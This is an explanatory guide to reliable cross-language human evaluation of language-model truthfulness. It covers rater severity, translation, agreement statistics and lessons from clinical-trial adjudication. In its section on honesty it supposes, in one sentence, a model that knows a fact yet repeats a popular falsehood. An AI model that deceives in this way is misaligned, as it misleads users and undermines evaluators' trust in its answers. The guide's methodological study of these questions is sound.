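# Designing reliable human evaluation of model outputs across languages and cultures

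## What must hold before truthfulness scores in two languages can be compared?

In human evaluation, people read a language model's answers and judge them against stated criteria, such as truthfulness. To test a model in several languages, evaluators usually translate one set of questions, collect answers in each language and ask native speakers to mark them. This gives one truthfulness score per language, but the scores may not be comparable.

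A study of chatbot answers about dental emergencies shows why that is risky. In *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 130 questions in English, Arabic and Chinese about emergencies in a dental practice, such as anaphylaxis and cardiac arrest. They repeated every question for a week in two wordings. Three reviewers per language, all with native fluency and knowledge of dental emergencies, marked the answers correct or incorrect. The English reviewers marked 5.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers wrong, and the Chinese reviewers marked 9.2% wrong. For ChatGPT-5.2, the English reviewers marked more answers wrong (7.9%) than the Chinese reviewers did (4.7%).

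DeepSeek-R1 may really err almost twice as often in Chinese, but the model is only one of four possible sources of the gap.

Models can do worse in one language than in another. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA, an English test of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. When asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, every base model tested (one without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions) answered that you get two earthworms.

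Translation may also have changed the question. *Mind the Gap... or Not* (2025) describes a human-translated mathematics test in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", which technically invalidated the question, although most models guessed the intended meaning. A question's difficulty can also shift without such an error. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, ran 102 models on the same 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages and ranked the problems by difficulty in each. The rankings correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian, but at only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

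Scores also depend on the raters. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians with ChatGPT on questions about medicines, evaluators at three levels of experience read the same 70 chatbot answers. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of them, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. Severity is a rater's steady tendency to mark more, or more serious, problems than others do on the same material.

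The last candidate is the standard of truth. The dental reviewers compared answers in all three languages with an American textbook and with guidance from British, Irish and American dental journals. An answer in Chinese that followed Chinese practice would count as an error wherever that practice differs from those sources.

### Truthfulness, honesty and attribution

Evaluators need to distinguish truthfulness from honesty and attribution before asking whether two panels measure it the same way. An answer is truthful if its claims are true. It is honest if it states what the model believes, to whatever extent a model has beliefs. Attribution concerns whether the source that the answer cites supports the claim.

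Suppose a model answers that a halved earthworm becomes two earthworms, and cites a children's science page that says so. The answer passes on attribution but fails on truthfulness. It is honest if the model absorbed the misconception in training, but dishonest if the model holds the correct fact and repeats the popular error anyway. Raters who read only the text can't tell which is the case, so they can score truthfulness and attribution but have no direct way to score honesty. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) similarly distinguishes truthfulness from faithfulness to a supplied text, and therefore uses questions with no text attached.

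TruthfulQA counts an answer that claims nothing, such as "I have no comment", as truthful, which complicates comparisons between languages. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had people judge the answers of one base model, Llama-3-70B, to the same 100 questions in each language. The raters found 36% of the answers truthful in English and 58% in Spanish, but 98% informative in English and 67% in Spanish. If every uninformative answer counted as truthful, only 34 English answers and 25 Spanish ones were both truthful and informative, which puts English ahead. English also moves ahead of Catalan and Galician on this measure. In Basque, however, 54% of the answers were truthful and 91% informative, so at least 45 were both, still well above English. The "no comment" rule therefore explains much of the pattern, but not all of it.

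### What a rating consists of

A truthfulness score looks like a single number, but several decisions lie underneath it, and two language teams can differ on any of them.

The first is the unit judged, which may be the whole answer or each claim within it. This matters because answers differ in length. Calvo Figueras and colleagues judged whole answers, and noticed that the best model they tested wrote longer, fuller ones in English. If 3% of claims are false in every language and errors fall independently, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with fifteen has a 37% chance. A rule that fails the whole answer for one false claim would make the language with longer answers look less truthful, even though the rate of false claims is the same.

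Evaluators may also score a translation of the model's answer instead of the original. In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) asked two Llama 3.1 models 54 school-level questions in twelve languages and ran the answers through Google Translate. Bilingual evaluators then checked the English text for errors and expected keywords. On a scale from 1 (nothing incorrect) to 3 (clearly incorrect), the smaller model averaged 1.93 in Hebrew and 1.04 in English. Berman and colleagues argue that literal translation is good enough for factual content. It may well be, but any mistranslation is still attributed to the model.

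Scales matter more than they seem to. Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, scored chatbot advice on diabetes medicines in English and Arabic as 2 (fully consistent with a guideline), 1 (partly consistent) or 0 (harmful or contradictory). Fully consistent answers made up 76.8% of the English set and 77.5% of the Arabic one, practically a tie. Harmful or contradictory answers made up 8.0% and 13.8%. Someone who reduced the scale to right and wrong could report no gap or a sizeable one, depending on where the middle category went. (With 138 answers per language, the statistical model found no significant effect of language on accuracy.)

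Instructions cover the cases that the scale leaves open. Calvo Figueras and colleagues used a plain true-or-not label, but required raters to fact-check any claims or statistics in long answers that went beyond the reference answers. A team that skipped this rule would mark more long answers as true.

Truthfulness scores also depend on the sources raters may consult. Alomair and colleagues set one international guideline as the standard. Raters for Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), a dataset of chatbot answers to questions about migration and asylum, could use Google Search to check laws, contact details and the names of organisations. According to the dataset's notes, some raters did not fully verify these details. If one language team searches diligently and another does not, the second will miss more errors, and the model it rates will look better.

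### Reliability, validity and the ladder of comparability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, whether the same rater scores the answer again later or a second rater scores it. Researchers usually summarise agreement between raters with a statistic such as kappa or the intraclass correlation. A measurement is valid if the scores reflect the concept they are supposed to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies these two ideas from the social sciences to LLM judges, which are language models used to rate other models' answers.

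Reliable ratings can still be invalid. Ten raters who all believe the earthworm story will agree perfectly and all be wrong, and a test made of popular misconceptions makes this more likely. People who build tests don't always check for validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for language models) and found widespread gaps in validity. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports that the review's findings included vague definitions, thin sampling and missing reliability checks, and adds that the same concerns apply directly to translated tests used in place of native ones.

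Even if both panels are reliable and each is valid by its own standards, whether their scores can be compared depends on what the scores have in common. Psychologists met this problem long ago when they gave questionnaires in several countries. Van de Vijver, in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, distinguishes three levels of equivalence: the two groups' scores may measure the same construct, they may also share a unit of measurement, or they may share both the unit and the zero point. Celsius and Kelvin, for example, share a unit but not a zero point, so a rise of five degrees means the same on both scales, but a reading of 20 does not. For ranking models, it helps to add a level between the first and second, where the two panels agree only on which answers are better.

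| What the two panels share | Claim that this supports |
|---|---|
| Same concept | "Korean and French raters are both judging truthfulness" |
| Same ordering | "Model A beats model B in both languages" |
| Same unit | "A's lead over B is larger in Korean than in French" |
| Same zero point | "The model errs more in Korean than in French" |

Each condition in the table presupposes the ones above it. The claim that model A beats model B in Korean requires less than any cross-language ranking because it involves only one panel. The Korean raters must have a valid idea of truthfulness and order the two models' answers correctly. Their severity doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both models. It can differ, for example, if raters know which model wrote what, as the evaluator in the study by Alomair and colleagues did. The claim that a model errs more in Korean than in French requires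 every condition in the table, because a panel that marks a few more true answers as false has moved the zero point of the scale.

The dental figures include claims of both sorts. The English reviewers found fewer errors in DeepSeek-R1's answers than in ChatGPT-5.2's, while the Chinese reviewers found more. A Chinese panel that was equally strict with both chatbots could not cause this reversal, because its strictness would have lowered both scores. The reversal is therefore better supported than the headline claim that DeepSeek-R1 is worse in Chinese than in English. It still calls for some caution, because the significance tests treat the 1,820 answers from each chatbot in each language as independent, when they come from 130 questions asked fourteen times each.

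Scores can meet one level of comparability across languages and fail the next, and this happens often enough to worry about. The clearest demonstration comes from automated judges. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges mostly picked the better of two answers reliably in every language. Yet the prompted judges' average scores for identical content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. One judge chose the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with a single pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

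These judges are machines, and human panels may not drift in the same direction, but questionnaire research has found a similar mismatch in people. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* tested its scales on Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. The scales had the same structure and unit in both groups but not the same zero point, so the study advises caution in comparing the groups' averages. The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* showed a similar pattern with no language difference to explain it. They disagreed widely about how many chatbot answers contained errors, but all three found fewer errors in the physicians' answers.

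### Why clinical trials are a useful comparison

Evaluating a chatbot across countries is similar to judging outcomes in a multinational medical trial, where people in different countries have long had to apply one standard. Such a trial randomly assigns patients at many hospitals to one treatment or another, then counts an endpoint, which is an outcome chosen in advance, such as a stroke, a hospital admission or a score on a symptom scale. Death needs little interpretation, but many other endpoints require judgement, and the people judging them may work in dozens of languages.

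Adjudication means deciding by written rules how to classify a case. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) uses the example of ulcerative colitis, where someone has to decide from a video of the colon whether the disease is still active. A site rater works at the patient's hospital and may know the patient's symptoms and history. A central panel works elsewhere, sees only the video and judges cases from all the hospitals.

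Either kind of rater can make two kinds of mistakes. The false-alarm rate, φ, is the share of non-events that the rater counts as events. The miss rate, θ, is the share of real events that the rater does not count. For AI answers, the event is an error. A rater who marks 5 of 100 true answers as false has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one who lets 4 of 20 false answers pass has a miss rate of 20%. Two panels can have the same miss rate and very different false-alarm rates, so a single accuracy figure does not describe a rater well.

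Clinical trials have also had trouble comparing ratings across languages. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a 30-item rating of schizophrenia symptoms, exists in more than 40 official language versions. In *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity*, Khan, Yavorsky and colleagues (2013) analysed the scores that 1,169 raters from six regions gave to training videos in which actors played American patients, with subtitles or transcripts for raters who needed them. Although all the raters scored videos from the same small set, the regions differed significantly on a number of items. They suggest that the translations may not be equivalent to the original scale, or that raters from different cultures may interpret the items differently.

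Most clinical trials have an important protection that comparisons between languages usually lack. Each hospital treats patients from both arms, so a lenient site rater is lenient towards both treatments. Kahan and colleagues show that mistakes which are equally common in both arms shrink the measured difference between treatments but cannot create one where none exists. In a comparison between languages, local-language panels usually judge only answers in their own language, so one panel rates the Korean answers and another the French. Figures from *Human vs. artificial intelligence* illustrate how much separate raters can change a result. Each evaluator judged both sides and put the chatbot at least 26 and at most 39 or 40 percentage points behind the physicians. The gap would have been 16 points if the advanced evaluator had judged only the chatbot and the expert only the physicians, and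 49 points if they had swapped roles.

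## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can a high figure hide?

Evaluators usually try to show that human ratings are reliable by reporting how well the raters agreed. The same ratings can look mediocre or excellent depending on which agreement statistic they choose. Most evaluators also compute agreement separately within each language, so their figures can't show whether one language's raters are stricter than another's.

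### The main statistics

Suppose two raters mark the same 100 answers as true or false. They agree that 45 are true and 45 are false, and they disagree on the other ten, with each rater marking five of those true. Percent agreement is the share of answers on which they match, here 90%. This figure includes matches that happen by chance. Two raters tossing coins would match on about half the answers.

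Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. With *a* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

*e* is the share of answers on which the raters would match if they marked independently, each at their usual rate of marking answers true. If one marks a share *p* of answers true and the other a share *q*, then *e* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Here both shares are 0.5, so *e* is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for independent marking.

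Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which wastes information on an ordered scale. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a rater who gives 1 is closer to a colleague's 2 than a rater who gives 0. Weighted kappa therefore awards partial credit. With quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) writes out, two ratings *k* and *l* earn

w = 1 − ((k − l) / (highest − lowest))²

so neighbouring scores on the three-point scale earn 0.75 and opposite ends earn nothing. The evaluator averages these credits over the real pairs of ratings to get *a*, averages them over chance pairs to get *e*, and uses the same formula as before.

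Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formula α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same answer and De is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole set. Alpha works with any scale, any number of raters and missing ratings, which helps when each rater sees only some of the answers.

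For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) divides up the variance, the usual measure of how widely scores spread:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(answers) is the variance that comes from real differences between answers, V(raters) is the variance that comes from some raters scoring higher than others throughout, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. This is the "absolute agreement" version. The "consistency" version leaves V(raters) out of the denominator, so a rater who always scores a point lower doesn't reduce the result. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for ranking faces by attractiveness, but picking out all faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Truthfulness rates also depend on a fixed score, so they require absolute agreement too.

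Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, match statistics to the measurement scale and the number of raters. The table below mostly follows their advice. It includes Gwet's AC1 and its weighted form AC2, which define chance agreement differently.

| Statistic | Scale | Raters | Benchmark for the observed agreement |
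|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two | None |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories | Two | Independent raters who keep their own habits |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | The same, with partial credit |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more | Ratings drawn from the whole pile |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories | Two or more | Coin tosses on the hard cases |
| Gwet's AC2 | Ordered or numerical | Two or more | The same, with partial credit |
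| ICC | Any, given the right model | Two or more, preferably at least three | Total variance in the scores |

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is hard to interpret on its own because its value depends on how the raters were chosen and how it was calculated. Geijer and colleagues ask researchers to report whether the same raters scored everything, whether those raters represent a larger population, whether the figure describes a single rater or the average of several, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement.

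### When errors are rare

In a language where the model does better, two raters might agree that 85 answers are true and 5 are false, and again split on ten, with each rater marking five of those true. Agreement is still 90%. But each rater now marks 90% of answers true, so they would match by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

The raters in this language may be just as careful. Suppose that each of the four raters across the two languages wrongly flags 5.3% of true answers and misses 5.3% of false ones, and that their errors are independent. Where half of the answers are false, such raters produce a kappa of 0.80 on average. Where 5.3% of the answers are false, they produce 0.44. The second pair's kappa is lower only because their model gives fewer false answers, so treating kappa as a measure of care would wrongly suggest that they were less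 careful.

The fall in kappa does, however, reflect a real difference in how reliable the marks are. In the language with few errors, about half of the answers that each rater marks false are actually true, compared with about one in twenty in the language where half the answers are false. A low kappa is therefore a good reason to doubt individual marks, for instance when collecting the model's errors to study them.

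*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested how well six models replaced English idioms with Persian equivalents. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as an invention. They agreed more often on Qwen3-235B's outputs than on GPT-4.1's (95.9% against 90.2%), but kappa was lower for Qwen3-235B (0.58 against 0.80). In the final labels, 94% of Qwen3-235B's outputs were inventions, so two raters could agree on most of them without looking closely.

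The same study also had models produce an idiom from its meaning, and the results were similar. Agreement was 94.0% with a kappa of 0.58 for Qwen3-235B, and 91.5% with a kappa of 0.84 for GPT-4.1. Prevalence explains these figures less well than those from the translation task, which is the safer example. Only about 69% of Qwen3-235B's outputs ended up with the most common label, and with that distribution, 94% agreement should give a kappa near 0.87.

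Percent agreement can also fall simply because the model being rated has improved. Hosseini and colleagues point out that native speakers spot a crude invention at once but disagree about the plausible near-misses that stronger models produce.

### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy for kappa's behaviour when one label dominates. It has kappa's form, but replaces *e* with

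γ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of answers that the raters mark true. The reasoning is that raters are sure about most answers and toss a coin only on the hard ones. Gwet estimates the share of answers with a coin toss as 4π(1 − π), and half of those tosses match by luck. For the skewed table, γ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and AC1 is 0.72/0.82 = 0.88. For the balanced table AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. With agreement held at 90%, then, AC1 rises as errors become rarer and kappa falls.

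Vach and Gerke (2023) object to this approach in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that γ is the probability that two independent raters disagree, which makes it an odd thing to subtract from agreement. In one example, two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers false but never mark the same answer false. Their agreement is 80%, the lowest possible when each marks 10 false, and kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

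Kappa and Gwet's AC1 differ in what they assume raters do when they don't know the answer. Kappa assumes that a rater who usually marks one answer in ten false does the same when guessing. Gwet assumes that the rater guesses as if tossing a fair coin, and he argues, according to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, that chance agreement should therefore never exceed 0.5. Kappa's assumption seems more realistic for truthfulness ratings, because a bored rater who expects a good model will mark most answers true.

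Recent multilingual studies have nevertheless moved towards AC2, generally because their ratings cluster at one end of the scale. For *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual training set, raters judged examples in up to five languages, and most AC2 values exceeded 0.90. The calculation merged the two best grades into one, so raters who differed only between those grades were counted as agreeing.

The choice of agreement statistic can also change how languages compare. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), people judged whether document pages were relevant to a query, after a model had removed most irrelevant pages. For financial documents, alpha was 0.51 in English and 0.32 in French, which makes the French ratings look much less reliable. The gap is much smaller on AC2, which was 0.80 in English and 0.74 in French.

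Alpha and AC2 can differ widely on the same ratings. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored evidence and explanations for German claims from 0 to 10. Alpha averaged 0.16 and AC2 averaged 0.76. For the coherence of the explanations, alpha was slightly negative, although 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. The scores were close because both annotators gave nearly the same score to everything, but the items one annotator scored higher were not predictably the ones the other did. Such ratings could support a statement about the average explanation, but not a ranking.

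Agreement measured with AC2 can still be low. In *Beyond Factual QA*, Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three raters per language score question-and-answer pairs drawn from mentoring videos, and chose AC2 over alpha because the ratings were skewed. AC2 was 0.67 for Romanian, 0.37 for Chinese, 0.28 for English and 0.26 for Hindi. Each panel judged different videos, so the Romanian raters may have been more consistent or may have had easier material.

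A sensible compromise is to report more than one statistic, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) says some recent studies with very uneven labels have done. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of posts protesting against the withdrawal of a chatbot, two coders agreed on 94.9% of labels, with an average AC1 of 0.93 but a kappa and an alpha of about 0.51. The study also reports agreement on the rarer label alone, which is easier to interpret. In the skewed table above, when one rater marks an answer false, the other agrees half the time, compared with 90% of the time in the balanced table. For a study about errors, this figure is worth reporting alongside any coefficient, as is the table of counts.

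### Why "substantial" says so little

Many papers describe the coefficient with a word. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They conceded that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

By this scale, the skewed table shows moderate agreement if the evaluator picks kappa and almost perfect agreement with AC1. This happens with real data too. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke want researchers to stop applying these labels to AC1, but *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, still uses them for an AC1 of 0.88.

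Even a kappa described as "substantial" can hide a lot of disagreement. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, used GPT-5.5 to sort exam questions in 91 languages by the kind of regional knowledge they require, and compared a sample of its labels with people's. Kappa was 0.68, which they call substantial, but the model and the people disagreed on 24% of the sampled questions. That much disagreement might be fine for describing a large collection in broad terms, but it would be hard to accept if a conclusion depended on a difference of a few points between categories.

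Fixed thresholds can also lead people to reject good work on difficult questions. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, note that agreement on toxicity in online discussions is typically only 0.2 to 0.4. They suspect that the customary demand for 0.6 has led dataset builders to stop reporting agreement.

### One rater or the average of many

An ICC can describe a single rater or the average of a panel, and the two figures may be far apart. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. If a single rater has reliability *R*, the average of *k* such raters has

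R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

A single-rater ICC of 0.5 becomes 50/50.5, or 0.99, when 100 raters are averaged. So 0.50 and 0.99 can describe exactly the same people.

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026), three neurosurgeons rated 90 chatbot answers for patients recovering from back surgery, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.25 for one surgeon and 0.50 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.80 would take twelve surgeons.

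The prevalence problem also affects numerical scales, and it may explain the surgeons' low ICC. They gave the top score in 76.7% of their accuracy ratings, so scores hardly differed between answers. An ICC can be low in that situation even if the raters mostly agree.

Which ICC to report depends on how the study uses the ratings. If three people score each answer and the analysis uses their average, the average ICC applies. If three people score a small trial batch and then divide up the rest, the single-rater ICC applies because each remaining answer has only one rating.

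### A difference in severity that agreement cannot show

Averaging removes errors that vary from rater to rater. It does nothing about a habit that the whole panel shares.

Suppose a Korean panel and a French panel, with two raters each, both judge a set of 100 answers, 10 of which are false. The Korean raters both mark only the false answers as errors, while the French raters also both mark the same ten true answers that are loosely worded. Agreement within each panel is 100%, and kappa, alpha and AC1 all equal 1, but the reported error rate is 10% in Korean and 20% in French.

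The same thing happens with numerical scores. If every French rater scores one point lower than a Korean rater would, that point cancels out in any comparison between two French ratings, so the French ICC doesn't change. This is true even of the absolute-agreement version, because it only compares raters in the same panel.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, infer from kappas of 0.64 to 1.00 within English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin that annotators applied the guidelines consistently regardless of language. But kappas calculated within each language would look the same if one language's annotators were uniformly stricter. Geijer and colleagues warn that agreement statistics are only meaningful if raters interpret the scale in the same way, which is in doubt when languages are compared.

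Generalizability theory makes the gap visible by dividing the variance more finely than an ICC does. The researcher lists every feature of the study that might move a score, then estimates how much variance each one contributes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the approach to language models that rate the writing of language learners, with components for the response, the rating model, the prompt and their interactions. For truthfulness ratings by local-language panels, the components would be roughly these:

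- **Question:** some questions get better answers in every language.
- **Language:** average scores differ between languages.
- **Question × language:** a question that is easy in French may be hard in Telugu.
- **Rater within language:** some raters are stricter than others on the same panel.
- **Question × rater, and the rest:** raters disagree about particular answers, or are inconsistent.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* also distinguishes relative error from absolute error. Relative error includes only the components that change the order of the responses. Absolute error also includes those that move all scores up or down together, so it is the one that matters when comparing error rates between languages.

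In a hypothetical evaluation on a five-point scale, the variance between answers is 0.50, the variance from individual raters' severity is 0.05, and everything else adds 0.45. The ICC is 0.50 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of 100 raters. Now suppose whole panels also differ in severity, with a variance of 0.20. Panel severity is constant within any one language, so both ICCs stay the same. But two panels judging identical answers would typically differ by about 0.63 points (the square root of 0.20 + 0.20). Hiring more raters reduces the error from individual severity and everything else, but not the difference in severity between panels.

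Evaluators can't estimate that 0.20 from the usual data. With local-language panels, the language component combines the panel's severity, the quality of the model's answers and any effect of translation, and no formula can separate them afterwards. The study has to include something that connects the panels, such as answers that both judge.

A smaller decision is whether to treat the languages as a sample from a larger set or as the only ones of interest. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its essay tasks and individual raters as samples, but human and AI raters as two fixed groups. A report on five named languages would likewise treat language as fixed. Panel severity would then be five specific shifts instead of a variance, but it would be just as hard to separate from the model's performance.

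### Measuring agreement across groups of raters

Wong and colleagues offer a direct way to measure whether separate groups of raters agree. They had people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label the facial expressions in the same videos, four million judgements in all. Their "cross-kappa" works like alpha, except that every pair of ratings takes one from each city:

κₓ = 1 − d(same video) / d(any two videos)

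Here *d* is the average disagreement between a rating from one city and a rating from the other.

Agreement on "contentment" was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, respectable figures for judgements of emotion, but −0.03 between the two cities. Raters in each city had a fairly stable idea of which faces looked contented, but the two ideas were unrelated. By contrast, agreement on "sadness" was almost as high between Mexico City and Budapest (0.47) as within each city (0.51 and 0.52 respectively).

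Cross-kappa can also be low because raters disagree even with others in their own city. For "awe", it was 0.08 between Mexico City and Budapest, but agreement within each city was only 0.12. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two within-city figures. The result for awe is 0.69, so the cities resembled each other reasonably well on a label that raters in both applied inconsistently. For contentment in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, the result is −0.06, which means the two cities agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

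If the invented Korean and French panels both judged the same 100 answers, the cross-kappa between them would be 0.62, compared with a perfect 1 inside each panel. This lower agreement can occur because one panel is stricter, or because the panels are equally strict but object to different answers. Only a difference in strictness would bias the comparison of error rates. Comparing the share of answers that each panel marks false shows whether their strictness differs.

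Judging contentment from faces is more subjective than checking facts, so it is probably a worse case than most truthfulness ratings. But raters can judge a face on video without translation, while Korean raters who can't read French would need the French answers translated.

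## How do multinational trials adjudicate endpoints, and does it change the results?

Many multinational trials send suspected events from every hospital to one central committee of specialists, who judge them again after the hospitals have given their own verdicts. Researchers can then analyse the trial with each set of verdicts and compare the results. The number of events often changes, but the measured effect of the treatment usually doesn't.

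### One admission, step by step

A hypothetical patient in Argentina is taking part in a trial of a heart failure drug. She arrives at her hospital short of breath, with swollen ankles and a chest infection. The trial counts admissions for heart failure, so someone has to decide whether hers is one.

A charter sets out the rules for that decision. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021), a summary of a workshop held there, includes a regulator's list of what a charter should cover: the members' qualifications, the events they judge, how the trial finds those events, the minimum data for a verdict, what happens when reviewers disagree or data are missing, and how to check quality. The charter also defines the endpoint. Heart failure definitions commonly require documented symptoms, physical signs and treatment, so breathlessness alone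 would not be enough.

Often, a case reaches the committee because the site doctor reported it. PURSUIT, a trial of the anti-clotting drug eptifibatide in 10,948 patients from 27 countries, used a computer program to search every patient's data for signs of a new heart attack, such as raised cardiac enzymes (proteins that leak from damaged heart muscle), whether or not the doctor had reported one. Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues describe the program in *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial*.

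Next, staff assemble a package of documents. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes the package used in POINT, a trial of clopidogrel plus aspirin after minor strokes and warning strokes in 4,881 patients across ten countries. The package contained a checklist, the discharge summary, consultation notes, scan reports, laboratory values and a short narrative by the site doctor. The Argentine patient's notes would be in Spanish, so a committee working in English would need a translation. When possible, the PURSUIT team assigned translation to doctors who read the language.

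The adjudicators are blinded to the patient's treatment, and staff remove anything in the documents that would reveal it. The adjudicators may still know the hospital's diagnosis. In POINT, their task was to confirm or refute that diagnosis, which may have nudged them towards agreeing with it.

Two specialists then read the package separately. Suppose one concludes that the infection explains the breathlessness, while the other thinks the swollen ankles and a higher dose of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) point to heart failure. In many heart failure trials, the whole committee would discuss the case, and the chair would break a tie. POINT used a third adjudicator instead, and the chair decided only if all three disagreed. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* reports that in ADVANCE, a diabetes trial, the committee also had to supply its own diagnosis whenever it rejected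 the hospital's.

Some committees check their own work. In PURSUIT, senior cardiologists judged 10% of the cases on which both reviewers had agreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and found no systematic inconsistencies. POINT had no such check, so it is unknown whether its adjudicators would have judged the same case the same way twice.

### How often committees reject an admission

*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared committees' and investigators' classifications in seven trials with 46,691 patients. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employed several of the researchers. Committees confirmed between 87.9% and 99.2% of the deaths that investigators had attributed to cardiovascular causes, but only 61.6% to 88.0% of the heart failure admissions.

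Some rejections are intended, because organisers encourage hospitals to report anything suspicious and let the committee sort it out. But patients whose admissions were rejected generally fared no better afterwards than those with confirmed heart failure, which suggests that the rejected admissions were not mostly false alarms.

| Trial | Reported admissions confirmed | Died after a confirmed first admission | Died after a rejected first admission | Died with no reported admission |
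|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM-HF | 68.0% | 36.7% | 36.4% | 14.2% |
| ATMOSPHERE | 62.2% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 20.4% |
| PARAGON-HF | 69.2% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 10.7% |
| ASTRONAUT | 80.0% | 30.0% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| RELAX-AHF-2 | 88.0% | 18.6% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| ALTITUDE | 61.6% | 33.2% | 34.2% | 9.5% |
| NAVIGATOR | 72.9% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 6.0% |

(The last column includes the few patients who died on the day of admission.) ASTRONAUT is the one clear exception, and only 95 of its patients had a rejected first admission.

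The deaths do not prove that the committees were wrong. Wandel and colleagues point out that patients with heart failure who are hospitalized for any reason are more likely to die. Still, nearly 92% of the rejections in PARAGON-HF were due to inadequate documents, not a different diagnosis. The committee members could not find the signs, symptoms and treatment that the definition required, and the charter did not let them accept the hospital's diagnosis without that evidence.

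Adjudication matters for a trial's conclusion if it changes the estimated treatment effect. Wandel and colleagues calculated a hospital-based and a committee-based effect for each trial and measured how well the first predicted the second. For cardiovascular death, R² was 0.80, where 1 would be perfect prediction. It was 0.79 for an endpoint that combined death and admission, and 0.57 for admission alone. The last figure is very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.10 to 0.83). R² also tends to be low when the effects being compared are all close to zero, and six of the seven trials found no significant difference in their cardiovascular outcomes. So 0.57 is weak evidence that adjudicating admissions changes results.

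The hospital reports also gave a more precise estimate of the effect on admissions, by a median of 23.6% on Wandel and colleagues' measure. This gain doesn't show that the extra events were genuine, because more events narrow the margin of error either way. False alarms would move the estimated treatment effect closer to zero, but there was no consistent shift of that kind.

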